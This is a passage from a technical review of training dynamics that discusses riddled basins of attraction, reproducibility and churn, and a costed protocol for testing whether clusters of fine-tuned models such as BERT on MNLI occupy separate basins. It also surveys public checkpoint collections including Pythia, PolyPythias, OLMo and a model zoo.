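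They also found that the weights are only part of the training state. Their optimiser, AdamW, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square. Changing either average separated the copies about as much as changing the weights did, so two models with identical weights can train towards different outcomes. For an optimiser with memory, a basin of attraction is therefore a set of complete training states, each including the optimiser's stored values as well as the weights.

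### Basins that no boundary separates

Ly and Gong argue that in some networks no change to the starting weights is small enough to guarantee the same outcome, because the basins of attraction are riddled. Every neighbourhood of a start in a riddled basin, however small, contains starts that lead elsewhere, and these fill a positive share of the neighbourhood's volume. The double well's basins at learning rate 0.2 are complicated but not riddled. The bands of starts that share an outcome become ever narrower near 1.87, but a small enough change to a start inside a band doesn't alter its outcome.

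To measure this, let f(ε) be the probability that two starts separated by a random change of size ε end at different destinations. For small ε, it typically follows a power law:

f(ε) ≈ C · ε^φ.

The number φ is the uncertainty exponent. With a single clean boundary, a change of size ε can only matter for starts within ε of the boundary, so f is proportional to ε, and φ is 1. Halving the uncertainty about the outcome then takes twice the precision. In general, going from ε₁ to ε₂ halves f when

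(ε₂/ε₁)^φ = ½, which gives ε₂ = ε₁ · 2^(−1/φ).

| Exponent φ | How many times smaller ε must be to halve f |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.080 | About 5,800 |
| 0.0126 | About 10²⁴ |
| 0 | No reduction is enough |

The value 0.080 comes from the 2026 revision of Ly and Gong's paper, for a network with four weights at a learning rate of 2.7. Since 1/0.080 is 12.5 and 2 to the power of 12.5 is about 5,800, halving the uncertainty takes almost four orders of magnitude more precision. Cutting it to a tenth would take 12.5 orders. (The 2025 version gave 0.0126 for the four-weight network.)

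The network has the same form as the two-neuron example from the section on symmetries, apart from fixed scaling factors. It learns eight random data points by gradient descent on all of them at once, so there is no minibatch noise. Riddling arises as follows:

1. If the two neurons have identical weights, they get identical gradients and stay identical. Training that starts on this plane of states never leaves it.
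2. At a high learning rate, the weights keep overshooting and wander chaotically within the plane. At a rate of 2.5, small differences between two runs in the plane grow by about 17% per step on average.
3. Differences between the two neurons shrink by about 6% per step on average, so the plane attracts nearby runs.
4. The shrinking is uneven. In about a quarter of 32-step stretches, the differences grow instead. Some runs close to the plane therefore get thrown out and end elsewhere, and starts that lead to such an escape exist arbitrarily close to any other start.

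The main alternative destination is a second plane, where one neuron's weights are the negatives of the other's. Flipping the signs of all of one neuron's weights turns each plane into the other without changing a tanh network's function, so runs that go to different planes can wander over the same set of functions. Much of the unpredictability in this model is therefore about which of two equivalent planes training reaches. The exception is a third outcome, in which the weights grow without limit.

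### A map with 1,772 destinations

Ly and Gong then mapped a deeper network, a VGG-12 image classifier cut down to 12,036 weights. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits, with half the training labels wrong. Every run used the same batches in the same order, with a learning rate of 0.1.

Ly and Gong took a grid of 255 by 255 starting points on a plane through weight space. The map is symmetric, so they trained networks from only one quadrant, about 16,000 in all, and mirrored the results to fill in the rest. After 30 epochs, some neurons, mostly in the last hidden layer, had shrunk to almost nothing. They defined each run's destination as the set of neurons that had shrunk this way. The map has 1,772 destinations, and neighbouring starting points often lead to different ones, so much of it looks like static.

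They estimated the exponent as 0.000 ± 0.002 by training 1,000 networks at each of many values of ε, over ten orders of magnitude. Even with an exponent of 0.002, halving the uncertainty about which destination a network reaches would take about 150 orders of magnitude more precision, far more than computer arithmetic offers. When they flipped the least significant bit of one weight, 60.7% of the resulting networks reached the same destination. The chance that exactly one of two such networks reaches it is 2 × 0.607 × 0.393, or 0.477, close to the 0.5 for fair coin tosses.

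On an ordinary processor, the same start always gave the same result, but knowing that result doesn't help to predict the result from a neighbouring start.

The number of destinations overstates how many kinds of network there are, because two networks with different vanished neurons may be reordered copies of each other. Churn avoids this problem because it compares only the networks' predictions. It was 2.9% in the main experiment, which is substantial given that two networks with the average test accuracy of 97.6% could disagree on at most about 4.8% of the images.

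### Why one study finds stability and the other does not

In both studies, changing one weight or one bit at the start of training can alter the outcome. Their results for later training seem to conflict. Kwok and colleagues found that small changes soon stopped producing barriers, whereas in a riddled basin there are always nearby states that lead to a different outcome.

The two studies' results differ partly because they define the outcome differently. Two digit classifiers could have different vanished neurons, disagree on 2.9% of images and still have no barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues found that copies without a barrier had somewhat different internal representations. Measuring barriers between Ly and Gong's networks would show how many of the 1,772 destinations lie in separate linear basins.

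The learning rates also differ. Both studies use 0.1 for their main image classifiers, but Kwok and colleagues raise the rate to 0.1 and then steadily lower it. The smaller steps that result should end the chaotic wandering that riddling depends on. In the four-weight network, Ly and Gong found no riddling at a rate of 0.1, a mixture of riddled and ordinary regions at 1, and full riddling at 2.7. However, a rate of 0.1 can be low for one architecture and high for another.

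The timing of the perturbation also matters. Ly and Gong's maps vary the starting weights, while Kwok and colleagues' stable results come from perturbations made during training or after pre-training. Sensitivity can fall during training even if basins are riddled, because as a run approaches its destination, a shrinking share of the points around it lead elsewhere, though the share never reaches zero. Kwok and colleagues averaged three runs per setting in their ResNet-20 experiments. If one perturbation in ten sent a run elsewhere, three perturbed runs would all reach the original destination 73% of the time. Their results therefore don't exclude rare escapes, although escapes that rare would matter less in practice.

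### What riddling would mean for clusters

A riddled basin is still a basin of attraction, with a definite set of starting points that has positive volume. But no surface separates it from its neighbours. The trained models can form tight, well-separated clusters even though the starting points that lead to them are mixed at every scale. In the four-weight network, nearly every run that doesn't diverge ends near one of two planes, so someone who looked only at the endpoints would see two distinct groups and might assume that a ridge separates their basins.

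If the basin is riddled, a perturbation of any size has some probability of changing where a run ends up, so one rerun that returns to its cluster is weak evidence that the cluster is stable. Picturing the basin as a bowl would mislead anyone running this test, because a perturbation that stays inside a bowl never changes the outcome. In the VGG-12 experiment, someone who flipped a single bit would have had a 61% chance of seeing the usual destination and might have concluded that it was stable.

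One result suggests that the BERT clusters are not riddled in this way. When Juneja and colleagues trained the classification head first, every run began full fine-tuning from about the same place, and the MNLI clusters nearly disappeared. If the exponent were near zero, bringing the starts closer together should hardly have changed the mix of outcomes. This isn't conclusive, because training the head first also moved the starts to a different region, perhaps one where few starts lead to the other cluster.

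### How far the evidence for riddling reaches

The effect doesn't require mislabelled data. Ly and Gong used it because it makes the task harder and neurons vanish sooner, which shortens the experiments. With correct labels, the exponent was −0.003 ± 0.007, again consistent with zero. Outcomes were much more reproducible at a smaller learning rate, with churn of 3.5% at 0.1 and about 0.4% at 0.001.

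Model size is a more serious limit, because mapping a basin takes thousands of training runs. The largest model tested was BERT, which Ly and Gong fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. At a learning rate of 0.00005, models trained from nearby starting points disagreed on 27% of reviews on average, however close those points were. With only two classes, one of two disagreeing models must be wrong, so 27% disagreement means an average error rate of at least 13.5%. Some of these models may therefore have trained poorly.

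At a learning rate of 0.0000001, churn fell to 0.1%. But these runs started near a model that had already been fine-tuned, and their steps were 500 times smaller, so the copies may have agreed mainly because their weights hardly changed.

The destinations may also change with further training, as Ly and Gong expect for the VGG-12 map. One run of the four-weight network stayed on its plane for about 94,000 epochs and then suddenly diverged, so a map made after 1,000 epochs would have assigned its starting point to the plane. The claim that different outcomes lie arbitrarily close together is an extrapolation, because computers store weights to limited precision. For the four-weight network, the claim rests on a mathematical theory of riddling whose conditions Ly and Gong checked numerically. For deep networks, they infer from other studies that the same conditions hold.

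They also conjecture that good performance and poor reproducibility go together, because a learning rate of 0.1 gave both in the main VGG-12 experiment. This trade-off did not appear in their runs with correct labels, so choosing a learning rate that gives reproducible outcomes may not always reduce accuracy.

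## The training data a convincing test would need

Training more models and comparing only the finished ones won't show whether a cluster is a basin of attraction, so researchers have to plan the test before training begins. Earlier experiments supply most of the methods, but none applied every step to the same set of models. The individual tests in the protocol below come from published work, while their order, the thresholds and the budget are proposals.

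### Six claims and what would refute them

The researchers should first write down the training procedure, the rule that assigns a model to a cluster, the tolerance for a barrier and the length of training. If they leave any of these open, they can rescue the claim after a bad result by changing it. They can then test six claims:

| Claim | Data needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
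| 1. The cluster recurs | Finished models from new seeds, same procedure | New models fill the gap, or the group does not reappear |
| 2. A barrier separates it from other models | Final weights and training data | Straight lines to outside models on which the loss stays within the tolerance |
| 3. The barrier survives alignment and a search for curved paths | The same | One path to an outside model that stays within the tolerance |
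| 4. Runs enter the cluster and stay there at a constant learning rate | Checkpoints from the first steps to well past the usual end | Runs that leave, or a gap that keeps shrinking |
| 5. Perturbed copies return | Complete training states to restart from | Pushes whose effect persists in proportion to their size |
| 6. The result holds across stated learning rates and noise levels | The same data for each setting | A setting in the range where an earlier claim fails |

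A low-loss curved path between two groups would refute the third claim, but the test would continue, because groups in the same low-loss component can still have separate basins of attraction, as on the tilted ring. Such a path joins one pair of models, one from each MNLI cluster, so only reruns can show whether those clusters have separate basins of attraction.

The number of new seeds needed depends on how rare the cluster is. If 12% of runs end in it, as on MNLI, 25 new runs have a 96% chance of producing at least one member. If only one run in 48 does, as on CoLA, reaching a 95% chance takes about 142 new runs.

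Holding the learning rate constant removes one reason for a model to stay where it is, but the model could still be drifting slowly. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with a peak learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01. In a direction where the loss is flat, weight decay alone shrinks the gap between two models by one part in five million per step. Halving the gap would take about 3.5 million steps, or 100 times the usual number. Training for four times the usual number of steps would shrink it by less than 3%. The fourth claim should therefore state a length of training, such as "runs stay in the cluster for four times the usual number of steps".

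For the fifth claim, the direction of the push matters as much as its length. Random noise spread over BERT's 110 million weights moves the model only about a ten-thousandth of the noise's length along the line to the other cluster. Checking whether the model returns after such noise is a weak test, so some pushes should point straight at the other cluster.

The pattern of outcomes across runs is more informative than whether a single run returns to its cluster. With ordinary basins, only pushes beyond some size should send a run to the other cluster. On a ring or in a flat valley, pushed models can settle between the clusters. In riddled basins, the share of runs that switch hardly falls as the pushes get smaller.

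### Why weights alone do not fix a run's future

In the double well, two models with the same weights can end up in different minima because their optimisers have stored different values. Suppose both models are at w = 0.1, with the same loss and gradient, and the optimiser uses momentum, so that each step is 0.9 times the previous step plus a gradient step at learning rate 0.01. The models differ only in the previous step, which the optimiser stores. A model whose previous step was zero goes to +1, while one whose previous step was −0.05 crosses the hilltop on its third step and settles at −1.

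The learning rate and the order of the data can also change where training ends up, as earlier runs on the double well showed. Restarting a real job can change several such factors at once. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which adapts a speech recogniser to three languages, warns that two jobs of 20,000 steps are generally not equivalent to one of 40,000. A restart may rebuild the optimiser, the schedule, the random sampling and the position in the data differently.

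A rerunnable experiment therefore needs a longer record than most projects keep:

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| Weights | They determine the model's current outputs and loss |
| Optimiser state | Momentum and running averages affect the next steps |
| Position in the learning-rate schedule | A restart at another rate is a different procedure |
| Data order, and the position in it | It determines which examples come next |
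| Random seeds, and the current state of every random-number generator | They determine any remaining random choices, such as which units training switches off at each step |
| Scaling factor, if training uses low-precision arithmetic | It affects which updates training skips |
| Code, settings, software versions and type of hardware | Small numerical differences can grow |
| Dense early checkpoints | Runs may separate in the first 1 or 2% of training |
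| A fixed evaluation set, with each model's outputs on it | Every model and checkpoint needs the same test |

The computing service limited session length, so *CropCop* (2026), a plant disease classifier, saved nearly all of the training state in this table to stop an interrupted session from "silently becoming a different experiment". Training skipped ten updates for numerical reasons, and the code left the optimiser's state unchanged each time.

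Saving this much need not slow training noticeably. *SOLAR* (2026), a method for adjusting the learning rate in language-model pre-training, saves a full state every 1,000 updates, which adds 0.59% to the training time of a model with 1 billion weights. In a test after a deliberate eightfold jump in the learning rate, restoring the saved state and using the same training samples reproduced the original trajectory to within 0.0000003.

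Early checkpoints should be closer together than late ones. In a BERT run of 34,110 steps, the first 1% is over by step 341. Even later in training, 1,000 steps can be too long a gap. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* was made because the public Pythia checkpoints were too far apart to show a temporary dip below chance in the model's score on a test of who did what in a sentence. Checkpoints every 50 steps located the lowest point at step 2,850.

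The evaluation set should include a sample of the training data, because the training loss defines the loss surface. It should also include a behavioural test on which the clusters differ. Saving the answer to each question, not just the average, lets researchers later apply a distance measure devised after training.

### Regenerating checkpoints instead of storing them

Storing complete states quickly becomes impractical. BERT's weights take about 0.44 gigabytes, and the two running averages in its optimiser triple that. A save every 100 steps would fill about 450 gigabytes per run, or 45 terabytes for 100 runs. Most of those files would be useless, but the researchers can't tell which runs to branch from until they know where the runs end.

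*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* avoids this problem by regenerating checkpoints:

1. Train every run and record the loss, the size of the weights and a hash every 100 steps, without saving the weights. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does.)
2. Choose the checkpoints to study by a rule fixed in advance.
3. Train the chosen runs again from their seeds, and save the model at the chosen steps.
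4. Stop if the hash, loss or size of the weights differs from the first run.

For the BERT experiment, researchers could cluster the finished models, choose 20 runs and save five states from each. That would take about 130 gigabytes instead of 45 terabytes. They should include the optimiser's state in the hash, since the reruns depend on it too.

The method works only if repeating a run gives bit-for-bit identical results, so the arithmetic has to be deterministic. The study also guarded against a restored model sharing memory with the saved checkpoint, which would let training on one branch change the starting point of the next.

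All of this ran on a single workstation, but large pre-training jobs are harder to repeat. The *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints* describes checkpoints that the developers generated after the original training, from the same starting weights, and notes that they aren't identical to the original run. It is safer to save complete states the first time such a job runs.

### What makes two training states equivalent

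The same study examines when two checkpoints are equivalent, meaning that they respond alike to a disturbance in further training. Its models were one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97. From each of 114 checkpoints, it restarted training three times with the weight decay tripled for 200 steps and three times without this disturbance. It paired each disturbed run with an undisturbed run that saw the same batches, so the difference in their test loss measured the response to the disturbance alone.

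The responses were highly reproducible after 500 steps. After removing differences between whole runs, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the remaining variation, and differences between repeated continuations for the other 7%. The checkpoints' share fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000, because the continuations drifted apart for reasons unrelated to the checkpoint.

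A basin test has to follow branches to the end of training, where this extra variation is likely to be large. Averaging several continuations helps. If one gives a share of 53%, the average of six gives about 87%.

The study then tried to identify checkpoints that respond alike using 15 descriptions of each checkpoint's weights, internal representations and gradients. Within a run, these descriptions helped predict how the response would vary. Across runs, adding them to simple measures such as the loss seemed to improve the matching of checkpoints by 16.1%. But when the descriptions were shuffled between runs, the typical improvement was still 12.9%, and 30% of the shuffles did at least as well as the real data.

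So two checkpoints from different runs may look alike on all these measures and still develop differently with further training. The test might have missed a weak signal, and the result covers only one small architecture, one task and one kind of disturbance. For now, it is a reason to rerun training rather than infer where a run will end up from a description of its current state.

Equivalence in this sense is also stricter than sharing a basin. In the double well, w = 0.5 and w = 1 both lead to +1, but they respond differently to a burst of weight decay. The claim that two states share a basin is therefore refuted only if they lead to different destinations, not if they merely respond differently.

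### What the reruns would cost

Juneja and colleagues report that fine-tuning 100 BERT models on QQP took about 500 GPU-hours, or 5 per model. Measuring the loss on the lines between all pairs of models took another 114 GPU-hours. MNLI has a training set of similar size, so testing its clusters would take roughly the same compute.

The central experiment would use 20 parent runs, ten from each cluster. Each parent would have six children at each of five branch times, at one sixth, two sixths and so on up to five sixths of training. That makes 20 × 5 × 6 = 600 continuations. On average, a child has half of training left, which takes 2.5 GPU-hours, so the total is 600 × 2.5 = 1,500 GPU-hours.

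| Step | Amount of work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Train models from new seeds | 100 full runs | 500 |
| Measure barriers between them | 4,950 pairs | 114 |
| Regenerate the parents' training states | 20 runs | Up to 100 |
| Train with the learning rate held constant after warm-up | 20 runs of four times the usual length | 400 |
| Train the perturbed copies | 600 continuations | 1,500 |
| Sort the copies into clusters | 12,000 pairs | About 280 |

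The total is about 2,900 GPU-hours, roughly three times what Juneja and colleagues used for their whole paper. The last row assumes that the researchers compare each copy with ten reference models from each cluster. Comparing each copy with all the other models would take over 4,000 GPU-hours for that step alone.

Searching for a curved path takes little extra compute if an easy method works, as it did for one pair of MNLI models. If the easy method fails, the search could take a lot of compute. Tian and colleagues' layer-by-layer search needed at least 119 times as many passes through the data as training one of the endpoint models. At that ratio, searching between a single pair of BERT models would take about 600 GPU-hours.

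Evenly spaced branch times are simple to budget for, but they miss the start of training because the first falls at step 5,685, after the learning rate has finished rising. If where the runs would end up was already settled by then, every child would return, and the experiment wouldn't show when or how it was settled. Adding a branch time around step 200 would require 120 nearly complete runs, or about 600 GPU-hours.

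At the last branch time, by contrast, the learning rate is less than a fifth of its peak, so a push could persist simply because the remaining steps are small. Repeating the branches at a constant learning rate would show whether the small steps are responsible, and would take another 1,500 GPU-hours plus sorting. Each additional learning rate, batch size or push size would take about the same, so testing three learning rates with three push sizes would take roughly 16,000 GPU-hours. A first study would probably have to cover only a narrow range.

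### How much a run of returns can prove

At each branch time, the design gives 60 children per cluster, six from each of ten parents. Suppose all 60 return to their parent's cluster. If the true rate of escape is p and the children are independent, the chance of seeing no escape is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

Sixty returns are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with an escape rate as high as about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 independent branches without an escape.

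But the children of one parent aren't independent, because they start from the same state. If the parent was far from any boundary, all six will probably return. A rough correction is to divide the number of children by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of children per parent and r is the correlation between siblings' outcomes.

| Correlation between siblings | Equivalent number of independent branches | Highest escape rate still compatible with no escapes |
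|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% |
| 0.5 | About 17 | 16% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Adding more children per parent wouldn't remove the limit in the last row, because there would still be only ten parents. Using 60 parents with one child each would, but if 12% of runs end in the smaller cluster, finding 60 such runs would take about 500 full runs, or 2,500 GPU-hours. Pooling the five branch times and reporting no escapes in 300 would also be a mistake, because children that branch late have less time to escape and share parents with those that branch early.

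These limits apply to claims that escape is rare. A few children are enough to show that the perturbation can change which cluster a run ends in, as long as they clearly move to the other cluster and stay there, and unperturbed copies of the same states do not move.

### What public checkpoints already allow

Some of this work can start from existing models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the best public collection for comparing seeds. It adds 45 pre-training runs to the Pythia family, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run has 154 checkpoints, including eleven from the first 512 steps, which makes about 7,000 new checkpoints in total. The release also includes the shuffled training data for each seed.

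With ten seeds per size, researchers can check whether groups of runs form, when they form and whether barriers separate them. But a cluster that attracts 12% of runs would have no members among ten seeds 28% of the time. Each seed also changes both the starting weights and the data, so a difference between two seeds can't be traced to the starting weights alone. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that even the training sequences differ between seeds, because the software shuffles the documents before joining them into sequences.

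Van der Wal and colleagues have already used the collection to test early prediction. They sorted every checkpoint into one of five states using statistics of the weights, then tried to predict a model's final accuracy from the time it spent in each state. Among the models with 410 million weights, the two runs with loss spikes followed unusual routes through these states well before their accuracy dropped. But reliable prediction required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

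Pythia Paths, an independent guide to the released files, found that until February 2026 the files for the smallest original models, with 14 million and 31 million weights, held versions trained on data with duplicates removed. The nine new seeds used the full data. Any study that compared the old files with the new seeds was therefore comparing models with different training losses as well as different seeds, and could have found a cluster for that reason.

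Restarting a Pythia run is harder than reading its weights. *Pythia* (2023) introduced the original family with tools for rebuilding the exact order of the training data. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* adds the optimiser's running averages and the training settings for one of the models. Pythia Paths also found the schedule position and random-number state in some of the original files, but coverage is uneven. It recommends restoring a state, taking one step, and checking whether the loss and new state match the reference run before any branching experiment.

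The Pythia developers ran a kind of branching experiment. According to Pythia Paths, they resumed training from saved models and replaced masculine pronouns in the data with feminine ones for the next 7% of training, which lowered the models' scores on tests of gender bias. A basin test would then restore the original data and check whether the effect disappeared.

Some tests of movement need only the weights. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) used Pythia checkpoints to measure how often a weight's latest change has the same sign as its change over the next five checkpoints. The signs agree half the time for a random walk, nearly always for a steady drift, and about a third of the time for a weight that jitters independently around a fixed value. In the 70-million-weight model, agreement in the large weight matrices fell below half,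 which suggests that something was pulling many weights back.

A valley with a flat floor still has steep sides that pull weights back, so this doesn't reveal a basin. To test a pair of clusters, researchers could apply the same measure to movement along the line between them. Agreement near a third would suggest a restoring pull along that line, though 1,000-step gaps would hide anything that happens faster.

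The OLMo models, from the research institute Ai2, come with open data, code and training logs, so their training is unusually well documented. The 1-billion-weight model has early checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. But a single main run isn't enough to tell whether runs fall into groups. Old training states can also stop working as software changes. In *Optimizer and trainer states for OLMo-7B (Feb. 2024)*, the user rahuln reported in 2025 that the saved states of the first 7-billion-weight model did not seem to work with the OLMo training code.

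OLMo 2 does include some branched runs. For the 13-billion-parameter version, Ai2 ran the last stage of pre-training several times from one checkpoint with different seeds, then averaged the final weights. Ai2 released the averaged model, which suggests that no high loss barrier separates these runs. There are too few of them to look for a rare second group.

*A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) has the widest range of training settings. It contains about 2,500 models and more than 60,000 checkpoints. Ten of its collections contain image classifiers, one contains small GPT-2 models, and one contains networks that solve a physics equation. Within each image and language collection, the models vary in width and batch size. Smaller batches make training noisier, so the zoo is useful for testing the sixth claim.

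Each model has a settings file for recreating it, along with measurements of curvature and of the loss on curved paths between seeds. However, the image and language collections have only three seeds per setting. If a cluster attracts 12% of runs, three seeds have a 32% chance of including any of its members, and would probably include only one. The learning rate also changes during training in these collections, so a model may stop moving only because its steps have become too small. A researcher could use the settings files to train more seeds at the few settings where the barriers look most interesting.

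| Collection | Seeds per setting | Useful for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 10, counting the original run | Whether and when groups of runs form | Each seed changes starting weights and data together |
| Pythia, larger sizes | 1 | Restarting training, where the saved states are complete | No groups of seeds |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | 1 main run | Early training under a fully open procedure | Early checkpoints come from a separate run |
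| Phase-transition zoo | 3 for images and language | How barriers vary with width and batch size | Too few seeds to find a cluster |

Other collections are stronger in one respect. Van der Wal and colleagues list ten GPT-2 runs with 600 checkpoints each, and 25 fully trained BERT models, five of which have 28 earlier checkpoints each. For each seed, Michaelov and colleagues used the same data across architectures, which separates the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

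### When only finished models or an interface is available

Researchers with only final weights can test for barriers, align the models and search for curved paths, provided they have the data needed to compute the loss. They can't find out how the original runs reached their clusters, but they can start a new procedure from the finished models, which is the way to make progress on BERT that takes the least compute.

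The proposed test would take ten public MNLI models from each cluster and make three copies of each, moved 10%, 30% and 50% of the way towards a model in the other cluster. It would then train all 60 copies for one more epoch at the original peak learning rate, with fresh optimiser averages, and train an unmoved copy of each of the 20 originals in the same way. The moved copies would take about 100 GPU-hours and the unmoved ones about 33.

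If a model at 0 degrees on the ring is moved 30% of the way along the straight line towards one at 120 degrees and then trained, it settles at about 25 degrees. With two separate wells, it returns to its original position. If the BERT models settled at intermediate positions, that would be strong evidence against two basins. If they returned, that would show that the clusters attract nearby models under the new procedure, but not that the original runs encountered a boundary during training.

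Researchers who can only query models through an interface can compare the models' answers, and sometimes the probabilities assigned to them. They can find clusters in function space and check whether the same groups appear with other questions. They can't measure the loss barrier between models, because that requires averaging weights they can't access.

Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. A researcher could repeat the same fine-tuning many times and check whether the results fall into groups. They could also run a rough version of the perturbation test by training a copy briefly on examples that favour the other group's behaviour, then resuming training on the original data to see whether the old behaviour returns. The results would apply only to the provider's procedure. If the provider hides the learning rate or resets the optimiser between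 jobs, the researcher can't tell whether the loss surface or the provider's settings caused the behaviour to return.
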